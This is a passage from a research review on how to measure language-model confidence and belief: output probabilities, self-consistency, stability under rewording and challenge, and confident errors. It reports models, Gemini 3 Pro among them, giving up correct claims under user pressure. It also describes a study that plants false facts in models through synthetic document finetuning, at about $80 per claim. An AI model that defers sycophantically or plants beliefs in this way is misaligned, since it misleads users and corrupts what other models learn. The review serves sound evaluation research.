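After the researchers instructed GPT-5.2 to have a friendly personality, it eventually withdrew its claim that the Moon landings happened and gave 50% as its credence if forced to choose a number. The researchers take this as a sign that its usual resistance is an imposed constraint and not a stable view of the world. But the instruction may equally have made the model more deferential without changing its view of the Moon landings. Gemini 3 Pro's behaviour fits this kind of explanation. It stated that evolution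 is false, then took this back under further pressure and described its earlier compliance as a mistake.

### Questions without an agreed answer

For political questions, researchers can't check whether a model gives up wrong answers more readily than right ones. According to *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025), Kabir and colleagues instead treat a model's ability to defend a position under argument as a sign of how deep its belief is. They tested 12 models on 19 statements about economic policy, such as "Protectionism is sometimes necessary in trade". Another model wrote a supporting argument and a counterargument for each statement. The researchers called a belief "true" if the tested model's opinion stayed the same and "pretending" if it changed.

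Eight of the models leaned left and four leaned right, including three that the researchers had trained to do so. Without being told to play a role, the left-leaning models held "pretending" beliefs on 52% of the statements and the right-leaning ones on 42%. The pattern varied by topic, and a model could defend one left-wing position firmly and abandon another.

The researchers then told the models to answer as a left-leaning or a right-leaning person, and repeated the arguments. They counted a model as consistent on a statement if it defended one side in at least one of the three settings and never defended the other side. They report that individual models were consistent by this definition on 58% to 95% of statements. A model could change its answer in the remaining settings and still count as consistent, so these percentages do not show that the models were much firmer than the first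 result suggested.

Changing one's mind about protectionism after reading a strong argument may be reasonable, so "pretending" is a harsh label for it. A fairer test of deference would follow the logic of AssertBench and check whether a model agrees with the supporting argument in one run and with the counterargument in another.

The "true" and "pretending" labels are somewhat related to uncertainty. Semantic entropy separated the two kinds of belief with an AUROC of up to 0.78, and above 0.6 for most models. The positions that models abandoned under argument tended to be ones on which their answers had already varied.

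## What the two readings predict when applied to the same questions

A researcher might use a confidence score to predict whether an answer is right, whether the model will keep it when a user asks it to reconsider or adds new information, or how the model will act when a decision depends on it. A score can be good for one of these purposes and useless for another. Suppose a model is right on 60% of questions and never changes an answer. Assigning 100% confidence to every answer would perfectly predict that the model keeps its answers, but would predict correctness with an AUROC of only 0.5 and an ECE of 0.40. The same model might or might not print "Directed by David Fincher" on a poster without checking, and this may depend on what it has been told about the consequences of a mistake.

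### Whether the model keeps its answer

In *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models*, Pawitan and Holmes (2025) made an early comparison of output probability with persistence. They asked GPT-4o, GPT-4-turbo and Mistral Large 2 for one-word answers to 187 questions about whether one event caused another and 250 about whether an argument was logically valid. They then asked each model to think again carefully. For the two OpenAI models, they also recorded the probability of the answer word.

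The models kept answers with higher output probabilities more often, but they still often changed answers with a probability of about 0.9. The probabilities also greatly overstated accuracy. Their median was above 0.995 in three of the four combinations of model and task and 0.93 in the other, although only 62% to 70% of the first answers were right. Accuracy stayed well below the output probability until that probability passed 0.99999.

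Persistence did not predict accuracy well either. The table shows how many right and wrong first answers each model kept, and the AUROC from scoring kept answers high and changed answers low.

| Model and task | Right answers kept | Wrong answers kept | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, causes | 87% | 77% | 0.55 |
| GPT-4-turbo, causes | 49% | 14% | 0.68 |
| Mistral Large 2, causes | 20% | 0% | 0.60 |
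| GPT-4o, logic | 88% | 70% | 0.59 |
| GPT-4-turbo, logic | 17% | 2% | 0.58 |
| Mistral Large 2, logic | 2% | 1% | 0.51 |

The wording of the request had an even larger effect. On the questions about causes, Mistral kept only 13% of its answers after the plain request to think again. It kept 98% when the researchers first asked for its confidence and then explained that they always ask models to double-check. The output probability of the first answer can't explain this difference, because the model computes it before the request arrives. That probability can help predict which answers the model will keep after a particular request, but not how many it will keep.

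*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) reports another influence of this kind. The researchers asked Gemma 3 12B, a small open model, to choose between two latitudes for each of 2,000 cities. The model's raw probabilities were too high, so they used a temperature of 3.3 to convert its scores into confidence, which would lower a raw probability of 0.88 to 0.65. This confidence predicted correctness well, with an AUROC of 0.88.

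The model then answered again, sometimes after advice from an invented second model. It changed 32.5% of its answers when the second prompt hid its first answer, but only 13.1% when the prompt showed it. When the prompt showed the first answer and included no advice, the model never changed its answer. Initial confidence was the same whether or not the model later saw its first answer, so predicting whether an answer will persist also requires knowing what the second prompt will contain.

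The length of the model's reply also matters. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) objects to a model's multiple-choice answer, lets the model write up to 96, 256 or 1,024 tokens, and then reads the probabilities of the four options again. According to its subtitle, reply length decides whether the objection makes models sycophantic or self-correcting. Two challenge tests with identical questions and objections could therefore disagree because one limits replies to a sentence or two.

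### Equal estimates, different responses to evidence

Ana and Ben had the same credence about their coins but different amounts of evidence behind it. In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the opposite mismatch in language models, where the evidence is the same but the responses differ. They gave a model either a full list of 64 coin tosses or a summary of the counts, and asked how likely the next toss was to land heads. An ideal reasoner would treat the list and the summary alike.

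The researchers picked cases in which the estimate based on the list and the estimate based on the summary agreed to within 0.02, then added the same 16 new tosses to both. In four of six models, the summary estimate moved 1.6 to 2.2 times as far as the list estimate. In Qwen3.8-27B, the list estimate moved 2.5 times as far as the summary estimate. In Qwen3-32B, both moved by about the same amount.

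Some of this difference could arise because a model's estimates follow one format more closely than the other. To allow for that, Li and colleagues measure how many new tosses the old evidence is worth:

w = m × a/S

Here m is the number of new tosses, a is how strongly the final estimate depends on the share of heads in the old tosses, and S is how strongly it depends on the share in the new ones. Suppose m is 16, and 10 more percentage points of heads in the old tosses would raise the final estimate by 6 points, while the same change in the new tosses would raise it by 3. The old tosses then count as much as 16 × 0.6/0.3 = 32 new ones. For an ideal reasoner who had seen 64 old tosses, they would count as much as 64 new ones.

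| Model | List, asked about the next toss | Summary, asked about the next toss | List, asked about the next 100 | Summary, asked about the next 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 53 | 42 | 24 | 128 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 28 | 107 | 38 | 151 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 27 | 25 | 20 | 9 |

The same 64 tosses count as a different number of tosses depending on their format and the question, and the largest model comes no closer to 64 than the others. When the question was about the next toss, Llama 3.1 8B treated the list as 21 tosses and the summary as 22. The gap between its matched estimates therefore came mostly from how closely those estimates followed each format. But a user who wants to know whether an estimate will hold still has to expect that gap.

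Writing out the reasoning mostly removed the difference between the two formats. When three of the Qwen models reasoned before answering, they wrote down the old counts and added the new tosses, and they weighted the old evidence as 58 to 67 tosses whether it came as a list or a summary. Among recent commercial models, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 also gave it a weight near 64 tosses in both formats, while GPT-6 Sol gave the summary only 0.55 to 0.73 times the weight of the list.

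Coin tosses are a narrow test, chosen because the correct response is known exactly. For ordinary facts, Dies and colleagues found that beliefs with matched probe probabilities differed only slightly in how much they moved.

### Whether the answer is right

Output probability has predicted correctness better than stability under reframing has, although some of the scores that predict correctness best hardly depend on the answer. Xia and colleagues compared ten confidence scores. They measured each score's robustness by keeping the answer fixed, changing the instructions in ten ways, and subtracting the score's average standard deviation from 1. They measured stability the same way, but across answers with the same meaning.

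They also measure sensitivity, which is how much more a score differs between answers with different meanings than between answers with the same meaning. Suppose two answers naming Fincher score 0.80 and 0.70, and one naming Tarantino scores 0.35. The average gap between the Fincher answers and the Tarantino answer is 0.40. The average gap among the Fincher answers is 0.05, counting each answer's zero gap with itself, so the sensitivity is 0.35. Sensitivity doesn't depend on whether the right answer has the higher score.

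These are averages over the tested models on PopQA, a set of short questions about entities that range from famous to obscure:

| Score | ECE | AUROC | Robustness | Stability | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length-normalised likelihood | 0.39 | 0.84 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.20 |
| The same after Platt scaling | 0.28 | 0.84 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.04 |
| Probability of "True" when asked about the answer | 0.33 | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.25 |
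| Stated confidence | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.07 |
| Probe that reads the question and answer | 0.14 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| Probe that reads only the question | 0.08 | 0.82 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

Before the model answers, the probe in the last row estimates whether the model will answer correctly. It has the best calibration in the table and ranks right answers almost as well as the likelihood does. But it would give "Fincher" and "Tarantino" the same score, so it can't measure the model's confidence in either name.

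Platt scaling raised the likelihood's robustness from 0.95 to 0.99 and cut its sensitivity from 0.20 to 0.04. We would expect both changes if rescaling had squeezed the scores closer together. High robustness is therefore of little value unless sensitivity is also high.

The robustness figures are also less reassuring than they look next to the large swings that Kim and Kang produced by changing the text before an answer. Most of that effect came with an instruction to give only a short guess, and all ten of Xia and colleagues' prompts contain a similar instruction. The ten prompts also leave the question itself unchanged.

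Xia and colleagues left out scores based on agreement between sampled answers, because their own measures already need several samples. Their comparison therefore can't show whether self-consistency or stability under reframing is better than output probability. They point out one weakness of counting matching answers. If five of ten answers name Fincher and five name Tarantino, both names get the same confidence.

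In *Factual Confidence of LLMs*, Mahaut, Aina and colleagues (2024) tested five kinds of confidence score on eight open models and found that paraphrasing hardly affected how well each score ranked its items. But for one kind, trained probes, confidence in some individual facts varied widely with the wording. The standard deviation across about eight paraphrases reached 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is roughly what would result if the probe gave 1 for half the wordings and 0 for the rest.

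Scores can separate true statements from false ones perfectly and still change with the wording. Suppose two true statements score 0.9 and 0.6 under one wording, and 0.6 and 0.9 under another. If every false statement scores below 0.6 under both wordings, the two true statements always rank above the false ones, even though each true statement's score has moved by 0.3. That shift may not matter to a developer who filters thousands of answers, but it matters to a user deciding how far to trust a single answer.

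When Mahaut and colleagues tested models on PopQA, most of the scores that needed no training were close to chance, including agreement among ten sampled answers. This is weak evidence against output probability, because they measured the probability of the words in the question, not the answer. Cox and colleagues and Wu and colleagues (who introduced C3) compared answers to one prompt with answers to several, so their studies give more direct evidence on what reframing adds.

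### How the model will act

If a model has a degree of belief, that belief should affect more than its answers to direct questions. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether a single number can account for a model's replies to many different requests about the same uncertain event. They used 500 cases for each of three questions: whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf is secretly the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment produced the higher average result.

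For each case, the model gave 16 separate replies. Three were judgements of probability, and 13 were decisions, such as whether to test the patient. Twelve of the decisions came from presenting four problems in three ways each. One of the four problems looked like this:

- Order the test if the probability of disease is above 33.3%.
- Missing the disease costs twice as much as an unnecessary test.
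- A bet pays two points if the patient has the disease and loses one if not.

A reasoner who maximises the expected result should act at the same probability, one in three, in all of them.

Smolin and Wilder then assumed that every reply depends on one hidden degree of belief, z. For a decision, the chance that the model acts is

logit P(act) = α + β logit(z), with β > 0

where logit(z) is log(z/(1 − z)). A stronger belief always makes action more likely, α shifts the level of belief at which the model starts to act, and β sets how abruptly it does so. The researchers fitted these quantities on some cases, and then used a model's replies to one kind of request in new cases to predict its replies to another kind.

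For the most capable models, the predictions ranked pairs of replies correctly 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A more complicated account with two hidden numbers did no better. The predictions were much less accurate for weaker models.

The researchers also measured how much of this predictive power a single stated probability provides. They divided its accuracy above chance (50%) by that of all the other replies together. If the stated probability alone ranked 87% of pairs correctly and the other replies together ranked 90%, the share would be 0.37/0.40, or about 93%. For the best models, the share was over 90%.

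This is evidence that researchers don't always need many reframings to find out what a capable model believes. The single reading was a number the model wrote down, so the result doesn't show that output probabilities would do as well. Stated confidence used to be much less informative. In Pawitan and Holmes's tests, GPT-4o and GPT-4-turbo stated a confidence of 100 for all 250 answers about logic, so those answers couldn't be told apart by confidence.

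The weaker models' decisions still followed a common degree of belief, but these models often required a higher probability to act when the problem was a bet. A weaker model's stated probability alone might therefore predict which patients it was likelier to test, but not the point at which it would start testing. The strongest models showed little of this effect.

A stated probability may also depend on the reasoning that precedes it. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case several times and sampled several stated probabilities after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the probabilities for a given case came from which reasoning the model had written. Replies that followed the same reasoning usually predicted one another better than replies that followed different reasoning. A probability stated after the reasoning the model will act on is therefore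 a better guide to what it will do in a conversation than one stated in a separate chat.

### Whether repeated answers settle down

Self-consistency treats each sampled answer as a fresh start. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, instead had a model write a series of answers to one multiple-choice question, with its earlier answers in view. Its own answers contain no new evidence, so its probabilities should not drift in a predictable direction. Statisticians call this the martingale property:

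E[θₙ₊ₖ | the first n answers] = θₙ

Here θₙ is the model's probability distribution over the options after n answers, and E is the average over the ways the series could continue. Suppose the model gives Fincher 0.80. If that probability would rise to 0.85 after the model answers "Fincher" and fall to 0.60 after another answer, the expected value is 0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.80, as required. If it would instead rise to 0.95 after "Fincher" and stay at 0.80 after another answer, the expected value is 0.92, so the increase in confidence is predictable from the model's own probabilities.

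In the example that Kim and colleagues plot, the average probabilities of Llama 3.1 8B drifted for about five answers and then levelled off. The researchers describe the settled distribution as the model's true belief. The results for Llama on CommonsenseQA (the everyday-knowledge questions in the C3 tests) make that hard to accept:

| Method | Accuracy | AUC (ranking score) | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
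| Ordinary single question | 78.0% | 91.9 | 0.107 |
| Series of answers | 50.0% | 85.6 | 0.127 |
| Series that starts from five ordinary answers | 78.0% | 92.7 | 0.197 |
| The same after training to reduce drift | 77.0% | 94.2 | 0.067 |

The plain series reached only 50% accuracy, far below that of an ordinary question. The sample list of mixed letters in the series instructions may encourage the model to vary its answers, although Kim and colleagues conclude that models use the list only for its format. Starting the series from five ordinary answers restored accuracy but raised the ECE. Settled predictions can therefore be less accurate or less well calibrated than the model's first response. The settled distribution also depends on how the series starts, so the problem of choosing a prompt remains.

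### Ignoring the wording but not the evidence

A useful reading should stay the same when only the wording changes, and move when the evidence changes. Dixon (2026), in *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities*, tested one probability estimate for both properties. Like semantic entropy, the estimate starts by adding up the probabilities of phrases that mean the same thing. If a model gives "urgent review" 0.45 and "immediate escalation" 0.15 after one prompt, and 0.20 and 0.40 after another, the urgent category totals 0.60 in both cases. A correction fitted on other cases then converts these totals into probabilities for the possible states of the world.

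Dixon used artificial problems with known correct probabilities, and two small OpenAI models from 2024 and 2025:

| Change to the prompt | Result for the two models |
|---|---|
| Paraphrase | The estimate stayed within a preset margin in 93.8% and 100% of cases |
| Same evidence, placed before the definitions | It stayed within the margin in 70.8% and 81.3% of cases |
| Contradictory evidence | It moved in the right direction in 95.8% and 100% of cases |

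Removing evidence also made the estimates less accurate, and an irrelevant sentence moved them only slightly. These results are encouraging, but the samples were small (24 problems for the first two rows and 12 for the third). The effect of order suggests that testing only paraphrases can make an estimate look more stable than it is.

The fitted correction raised the correlation between the spread of the model's phrase probabilities and the actual uncertainty of the evidence from −0.001 to 0.742. But because the correction uses known answers, it makes the result a better estimate of what the evidence supports, which may not be what the model believes. Dixon doesn't claim to measure a model's true belief.

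In a separate test on 200 market reports, the estimate from phrase probabilities picked the human-approved category 88.5% of the time, while the same model's stated probabilities did so 81.5% of the time. This doesn't conflict with Smolin and Wilder's favourable result for stated probabilities, which concerns the best models and how they act.

### Reading probability and stability together

The table pairs an output probability from one prompt with the results of a rewording test, which records the model's leading answer under each of ten wordings. The cutoff for "high" depends on the use, and the examples are invented.

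| | Stable: the same answer leads under all ten wordings | Unstable: the leading answer changes |
|---|---|---|
| **High probability** | "Fincher" has 0.97 after the first prompt and similar values after the others. The model strongly and consistently favours this answer. Its accuracy still needs a separate check. | "Fincher" has 0.97 after the first prompt, but "Tarantino" leads under three others. The 0.97 describes that prompt, so it is a poor estimate of a credence. Check whether the rewordings changed the question. |
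| **Low probability** | "Fincher" has about 0.55 and "Tarantino" about 0.45 under every wording. The model has a consistent but slight preference. Report the answer as uncertain, despite the perfect stability score. | "Fincher" has 0.40 after the first prompt, and three names take turns in the lead. There is little sign of a settled answer. Look it up. |

Neither reading in the table measures how an answer responds to new evidence or an objection. In Li and colleagues' experiment, two estimates could belong in the same cell and still move by different amounts after the same 16 tosses. A researcher who needs to know whether an answer will survive a particular kind of challenge has to test it with that challenge or a very similar one.

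### Access, queries and sources of error

The two readings also have different requirements. The counts below are typical of the studies so far and exclude the work of writing reframings or fitting a correction.

| Reading | Access needed | Replies per question | Main sources of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output probability | Token probabilities | 1 | Text before the answer, several wordings of one answer |
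| Stated confidence | Text | 1 | Habits of expression, earlier reasoning |
| Self-consistency | Text | 10 or more | Sampling settings, chance |
| Rewording or added text | Text | 6 to 60 | Altered meaning, too few framings, errors in matching answers |
| Challenge | Text | 2 or more | Deference, wording of the objection, length of the reply |
| Belief inferred from many decisions | Text | 16 | Choice of decisions, poor fit in weak models |
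| Trained probe | Model weights and labelled examples | 1 | Unfamiliar subjects, labels that don't match the model's own view |

In Mahaut and colleagues' study, probes ranked true statements above false ones better than any other method, but their ranking score fell by 0.15 to 0.31, on a scale from 0 to 1, on a new set of statements. Researchers who work through a commercial interface usually can't use probes.

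Repeating the same prompt may help very little. In Dixon's artificial problems, differences between repeated measurements made up less than 2% of the squared error for both models.

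## When stability misleads, and when instability does

A model may give the same answer under every wording because it learned a common misconception, or because it tends to pick option A whatever the question. It may also change its answer while its view stays the same, for instance when a new wording slightly changes the meaning of the question. Each of these problems needs its own check, and most of them also affect output probabilities.

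### Errors that come back every time

*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) examines wrong answers that a model gives repeatedly. Each model first answered by choosing the most probable token at each step, then answered 15 more times at a temperature of 0.5. A wrong first answer counted as a self-consistent error if all 15 samples meant the same thing as it did. Among nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, the larger ones made far fewer inconsistent errors but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more, so self-consistent errors made up a larger share of their mistakes.

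The researchers then checked how well several scores separate each kind of error from correct answers. The table shows each score's AUROC, averaged over four models and two sets of questions, one on science and one on trivia. They trained the probes on one set and tested them on the other.

| Score | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Output probability | 0.75 | 0.56 |
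| Probability of "True" when asked about the answer | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Probe on the model's activations | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| The same, combined with a probe on a second model | 0.92 | 0.83 |

Semantic entropy was bound to fail in the last column, because the researchers picked these errors for having no spread. The drop in output probability's performance to little better than chance is more informative. The definition isn't very strict, since at a temperature of 0.5, a one-word answer with a probability of 0.80 and only one alternative would appear in all 15 samples about 40% of the time.

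A model can also keep giving the same wrong answer when the prompt changes. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi, 2026) tested 16 models on eight multiple-choice benchmarks under several prompt formats. In one example, a pregnant woman needs treatment for suspected Lyme disease. The instruction-trained version of Llama 3 8B kept choosing tetracycline, which has known risks in pregnancy, regardless of the order of the options. The base version's answer changed with the order. An ordinary benchmark would mark both models wrong without recording this difference.

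Some subjects produce more of these persistent errors than others. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, GPT-NeoX, an old open model, got about 20% of the questions right. Its answers changed with the prompt format on only 23% of the questions, so it must have given the same wrong answer under every format to at least 57%. On Med-HALT, a medical benchmark, it got 29% right, but its answers changed on 52% of the questions.

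Output probabilities can't help here, because Ganesh and colleagues used them to pick each answer. They took the option with the highest length-normalised likelihood as the model's choice, so whenever a misconception persisted, it had scored higher than the true answer under every format.

Step-by-step reasoning reduces the number of errors but makes the remaining ones more alike. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, used two Qwen3 models that can answer with or without reasoning, with the same weights in both modes. He sampled eight answers per problem and computed the chance that two randomly chosen wrong answers match:

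C = Σ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / (n(n − 1))

Here n is the number of wrong answers and nₐ is the number that give wrong answer a. If three of five wrong answers name Tarantino and two name Coppola, C is (6 + 2)/20, or 0.40.

C was higher with reasoning in all ten comparisons (two models on five benchmarks), with a median increase of 0.133. On a set of graduate-level science questions, it rose from 0.650 to 0.771 for the smaller model. The median increase was nearly the same, 0.124, when Althoubi compared only problems that the model got wrong at least twice with reasoning and at least twice without. Reasoning also cut the share of problems on which fewer than half the answers were right, from 37% to 14%. A user would therefore see fewer errors with reasoning, but disagreement between samples would be less useful for detecting the errors that remained.

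The answer's probability was an even worse guide to whether it was correct. In the smaller model, correct answers tended to have higher probabilities than wrong ones when reasoning was off, but lower probabilities when it was on.

Comparing a model's answers with those of a second model can catch consistent errors that are peculiar to the first. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. But models from different companies learn from overlapping text, so they can also share errors. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) cites an audit by Ding in which confident errors recurred across providers. It also cites Norman and colleagues, who found that models grading answers without a reference answer agreed with human experts mainly on questions the models could have answered correctly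 themselves. A second model may therefore be least useful on the hardest questions.

Agreement between two models is an even weaker check when both are given the same documents. *TriShieldRAG* (2026) describes a test in which every document retrieved for a question contained false information. Models from three vendors had an agreement of 0.96 but were wrong 99% of the time. Detecting errors from shared misconceptions or shared documents requires comparing the answers with a source that none of the models relied on.

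It is still unclear why a single model's samples converge on one wrong answer. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) compares the agreement among samples with what several baselines would produce, but doesn't identify a mechanism.

### Confident errors on facts the model can state

Some confident errors concern facts that the model gets right elsewhere. To find them, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, kept only questions that a model repeatedly answered correctly. They then put a short passage before each question, such as a child's request for help with a school project, and collected the wrong answers. They measured the model's certainty in each wrong answer using the probability of its first token, the probability gap between the two most likely tokens, and semantic entropy.

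Even when the threshold for each measure was set to best separate right answers from wrong ones, between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers counted as certain. Models trained to follow instructions were more confident in their errors. About a fifth of the base Mistral model's wrong answers had a probability of at least 0.5, while about a fifth of the instruction-trained version's had a probability of at least 0.9.

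These errors don't look random. The researchers repeated the test with a different passage, about two students called Alice and Bob, and compared the two sets of confident errors. For Llama on trivia, 27% of the questions that appeared in either set appeared in both, compared with about 4% for randomly chosen errors.

A test that varies the context can catch this failure. Output probability and self-consistency can't if the researcher measures them under only one prompt, because the wrong answer is probable under that prompt and the samples agree on it. The control is to ask the question without the passage as well, as C3 does. If the model then consistently gives a different answer, that is a sign of the failure. This control misses errors that appear both with and without the passage, the kind that persisted in Ganesh and colleagues' tests.

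### The same answer for another reason

An answer can also stay the same for reasons unrelated to its content. If a model favours option A and Fincher is always option A, the model will choose Fincher for all ten paraphrases of a question. Althoubi reports that when Ding shuffled the options in a multiple-choice test, the accuracy of the majority answer fell from 0.50 to 0.29, so some of the agreement evidently came from the options' positions. The exact size of the drop is uncertain because the data came from runs by students who didn't record which version of each model they had used.

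The output probability of the letter "A" has the same bias, but swapping the options and averaging the results can largely remove it. Suppose the only options are Fincher and Tarantino, and Fincher gets 0.90 as option A and 0.50 as option B. The average, 0.70, is a better estimate of how strongly the model favours Fincher, and the gap of 0.40 shows how much the position matters.

Detecting a preference for "Yes" requires asking a negated question. This preference may explain why the model in Matta and colleagues' test was nearly certain of about five incompatible answers. Suppose a model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.90 for "Did Fincher direct *Fight Club*?" and 0.70 for "Did someone other than Fincher direct *Fight Club*?" The two probabilities should sum to 1, but they sum to 1.60. If the bias adds the same amount to both, that amount is 0.30, and the corrected probability for Fincher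 is 0.60. Paraphrasing only the first question would not reveal this. *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* takes the same precaution in its tests by pairing the statements a model should accept with their negations.

Training can also teach a model a stock reply. Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, asked models how likely various statements about everyday scenes were. In a trial run, GPT-6.1 Sol refused to answer every question about a person's race, ethnicity, nationality or religion. These refusals would look perfectly stable if they were counted as answers, but they don't reveal the model's estimate of how likely each statement is. Output probabilities are little better, because almost all the probability goes to the refusal. The simplest control is to count refusals separately.

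The most general check is to edit the question so that the answer should change. Replacing "Who directed *Fight Club*?" with "Who wrote the novel *Fight Club*?" changes the correct answer from David Fincher to Chuck Palahniuk. If the model still answers "David Fincher", it is responding to the title and not to the edit. The output probability for "Fincher" would stay high for the same reason.

Jhang's main experiment contains a version of this check. Each model read a description of a scene and estimated the probability of a statement about it. In separate prompts, the description was followed by an extra sentence that people had written to make the statement more or less likely. Two small models, Qwen3-8B and OLMo 2 7B, gave exactly the same estimate with and without the extra sentence for 16% to 29% of the sentences, depending on the model and the direction of the intended change. GPT-6.1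 Sol did so for 8% to 9%.

Not all of those cases are failures, because an estimate that is already 100% can't rise, and some of the sentences may have given no reason to change the estimate. When Jhang checked 20 other sentences from the same collection without seeing the labels, he judged that two had no effect and one pointed the opposite way from its label. A test that only rewarded unchanged answers would still count all of those cases in the model's favour, including the failures.

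It helps to report both the share of answers a model keeps after harmless edits to the question and the share it changes after meaningful ones. Suppose one model keeps 95% and changes 90%, while another keeps 98% and changes 40%. The second has the higher stability score but is worse at adjusting its answer when the question's meaning changes. Xia and colleagues' sensitivity measure serves a similar purpose for confidence scores.

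### False facts that researchers put there

In all these cases, researchers had to guess where an answer came from. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, removed the guesswork by making models accept 24 false facts and then measuring how deeply they held them. The facts ranged from believable to absurd:

| Kind of false fact | Example |
|---|---|
| An event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 |
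| An event before the training data ends | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 |
| A subtle technical falsehood | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
| An obvious falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law |

Slocum and colleagues compared three ways of implanting a fact, mostly in Llama 3.3 70B:

- Prompting puts the claim in the system message. Claude wrote 20 persuasive versions for each fact, and the researchers used the most effective one.
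- Mechanistic editing changes selected weights directly, so that the model links "cake" to 450°F, for example, instead of 350°F. The researchers used a method called AlphaEdit.
- Synthetic document finetuning trains the model on 40,000 invented articles, textbook passages and other documents that treat the claim as true, mixed with the same number of ordinary web pages.

They then tested three aspects of what they call belief depth. Generality is whether the model uses the claim in other tasks. A model that believes cakes bake at 450°F should use that temperature when it writes code for a smart oven and allow for it when it estimates a bakery's maintenance budget. Robustness is whether the claim survives scrutiny and argument. The last aspect is whether the model's activations represent the claim the same way they represent true statements.

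Prompting and synthetic documents both passed the tests of generality, except on some of the most obvious falsehoods, while mechanistic editing mostly failed. In the robustness tests, the researchers told each model that it had recently learned something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. They also had Claude argue against the claim for four turns, pointing out contradictions. Prompted models often gave up the claim, while models trained on synthetic documents mostly kept it and often tried to convince Claude that it was mistaken.

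More reasoning made little difference. Slocum and colleagues implanted six facts in Qwen3-32B and prompted it to look for contradictions, with up to about 1,200 tokens of reasoning. The model changed its position partway through in at most 10% of cases. In one response, it gave 350°F as the usual advice for cakes but still recommended 450°F.

The test of activations first used ordinary truth probes trained on general knowledge. These usually classified the implanted claims as true and the original facts as false, both in prompted models and in those trained on documents, so they could not predict which claims would survive an argument. A stricter test used a smaller model with 20 false and 20 true implanted facts, and probes trained specifically to find the false ones. These probes caught most of the false claims but missed all the false events dated after the training data ended and three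 of the five dated before it.

The study is strong evidence that how firmly a model holds an answer is a poor sign of whether the answer is true. False claims passed the tests researchers might use to identify knowledge, and the documents for each claim cost about $80 to produce. The documents' apparent reliability hardly mattered. Replacing invented experts with real ones, or removing all names and affiliations, made no difference. Even a notice at the top of every document that its contents were false weakened the model's hold on only the most obvious falsehoods.

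Firmness was still some evidence of truth, because claims that contradicted basic knowledge were easier to dislodge. A model trained to accept an inverse cube law of gravity used it to solve physics problems but called it an error when asked to criticise a text that stated it. That false law conflicts with far more of what a model has learned than a false report about a golfer does. A firm answer is therefore better evidence of truth when the model knows many related facts that would conflict with a false answer.

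A rewording test would have missed much of what the study found. When the researchers replaced the varied documents with 40,000 paraphrases of a single description, models did about as well on direct questions but much worse on related tasks. Direct questions don't show whether a model has connected a claim to anything else, so the control is to give it tasks that depend on the claim without mentioning it.

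Output probabilities failed in the same way after training, because training on documents works by raising the probability of their contents. Before training, however, the probability the original model assigned to the false option helped predict how well training would implant the claim, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.64 across five tests. The model's own plausibility rating of the claim was a worse predictor on three of the five.

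Asking a trained model whether it had any surprising beliefs often revealed the implanted one, but mainly because the synthetic documents used words such as "surprising" unusually often. A developer who suspects tampering would do better to compare the model's answers with those of an earlier version or with reliable sources. *Layer of Truth* describes how, when developers keep training a model on new text, repeated falsehoods can gradually shift its internal representations away from well-established facts, even if nobody planted those falsehoods on purpose.

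### Answers that move while the belief stays

Instability can be just as misleading, most simply when a paraphrase asks a different question. If a user writes "I think Tarantino directed *Fight Club*. Do I think Tarantino directed it?", the correct answer is "Yes". A model that replies "No, it was Fincher" has answered a question about the film instead of one about the user. Earlier work had found that even capable models are bad at acknowledging users' false beliefs. *Can LLMs Navigate Beliefs and Facts?* tested nine models with 18 ways of expressing a belief, and found that this weakness shrinks or disappears with some of these wordings. Apparent confusion about facts may therefore be partly a problem of interpretation. Researchers can check for this by asking people, or a separate model, whether two wordings would always have the same correct answer.

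Other framings leave the question unchanged but give evidence about the source of added information. Jhang presented each extra sentence both as something "you learned" and as something that "someone said". A report from an unnamed person deserves less weight than a known fact, so an ideal reasoner would usually move its estimate less after "someone said". The table shows how far the estimates moved in the expected direction, in percentage points. Movement is half the gap between the estimates after a supporting sentence and after an opposing one, so estimates of 70% and 30% give a movement of 20 points. A reversal is a move in the wrong direction.

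| Model | Movement, "you learned" | Movement, "someone said" | Reversals, "you learned" | Reversals, "someone said" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 18.6 | 16.6 | 14.6% | 17.3% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 20.0 | 15.2 | 16.3% | 22.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 25.3 | 19.9 | 9.2% | 11.7% |

Movement was reliably smaller after "someone said" in 13 of the 15 model set-ups that Jhang tested. A stability test that mixed the two phrasings would count the whole difference as sensitivity to wording, although some of it is reasonable. How large a reduction would be reasonable is unknown, because people labelled only which way each sentence should push.

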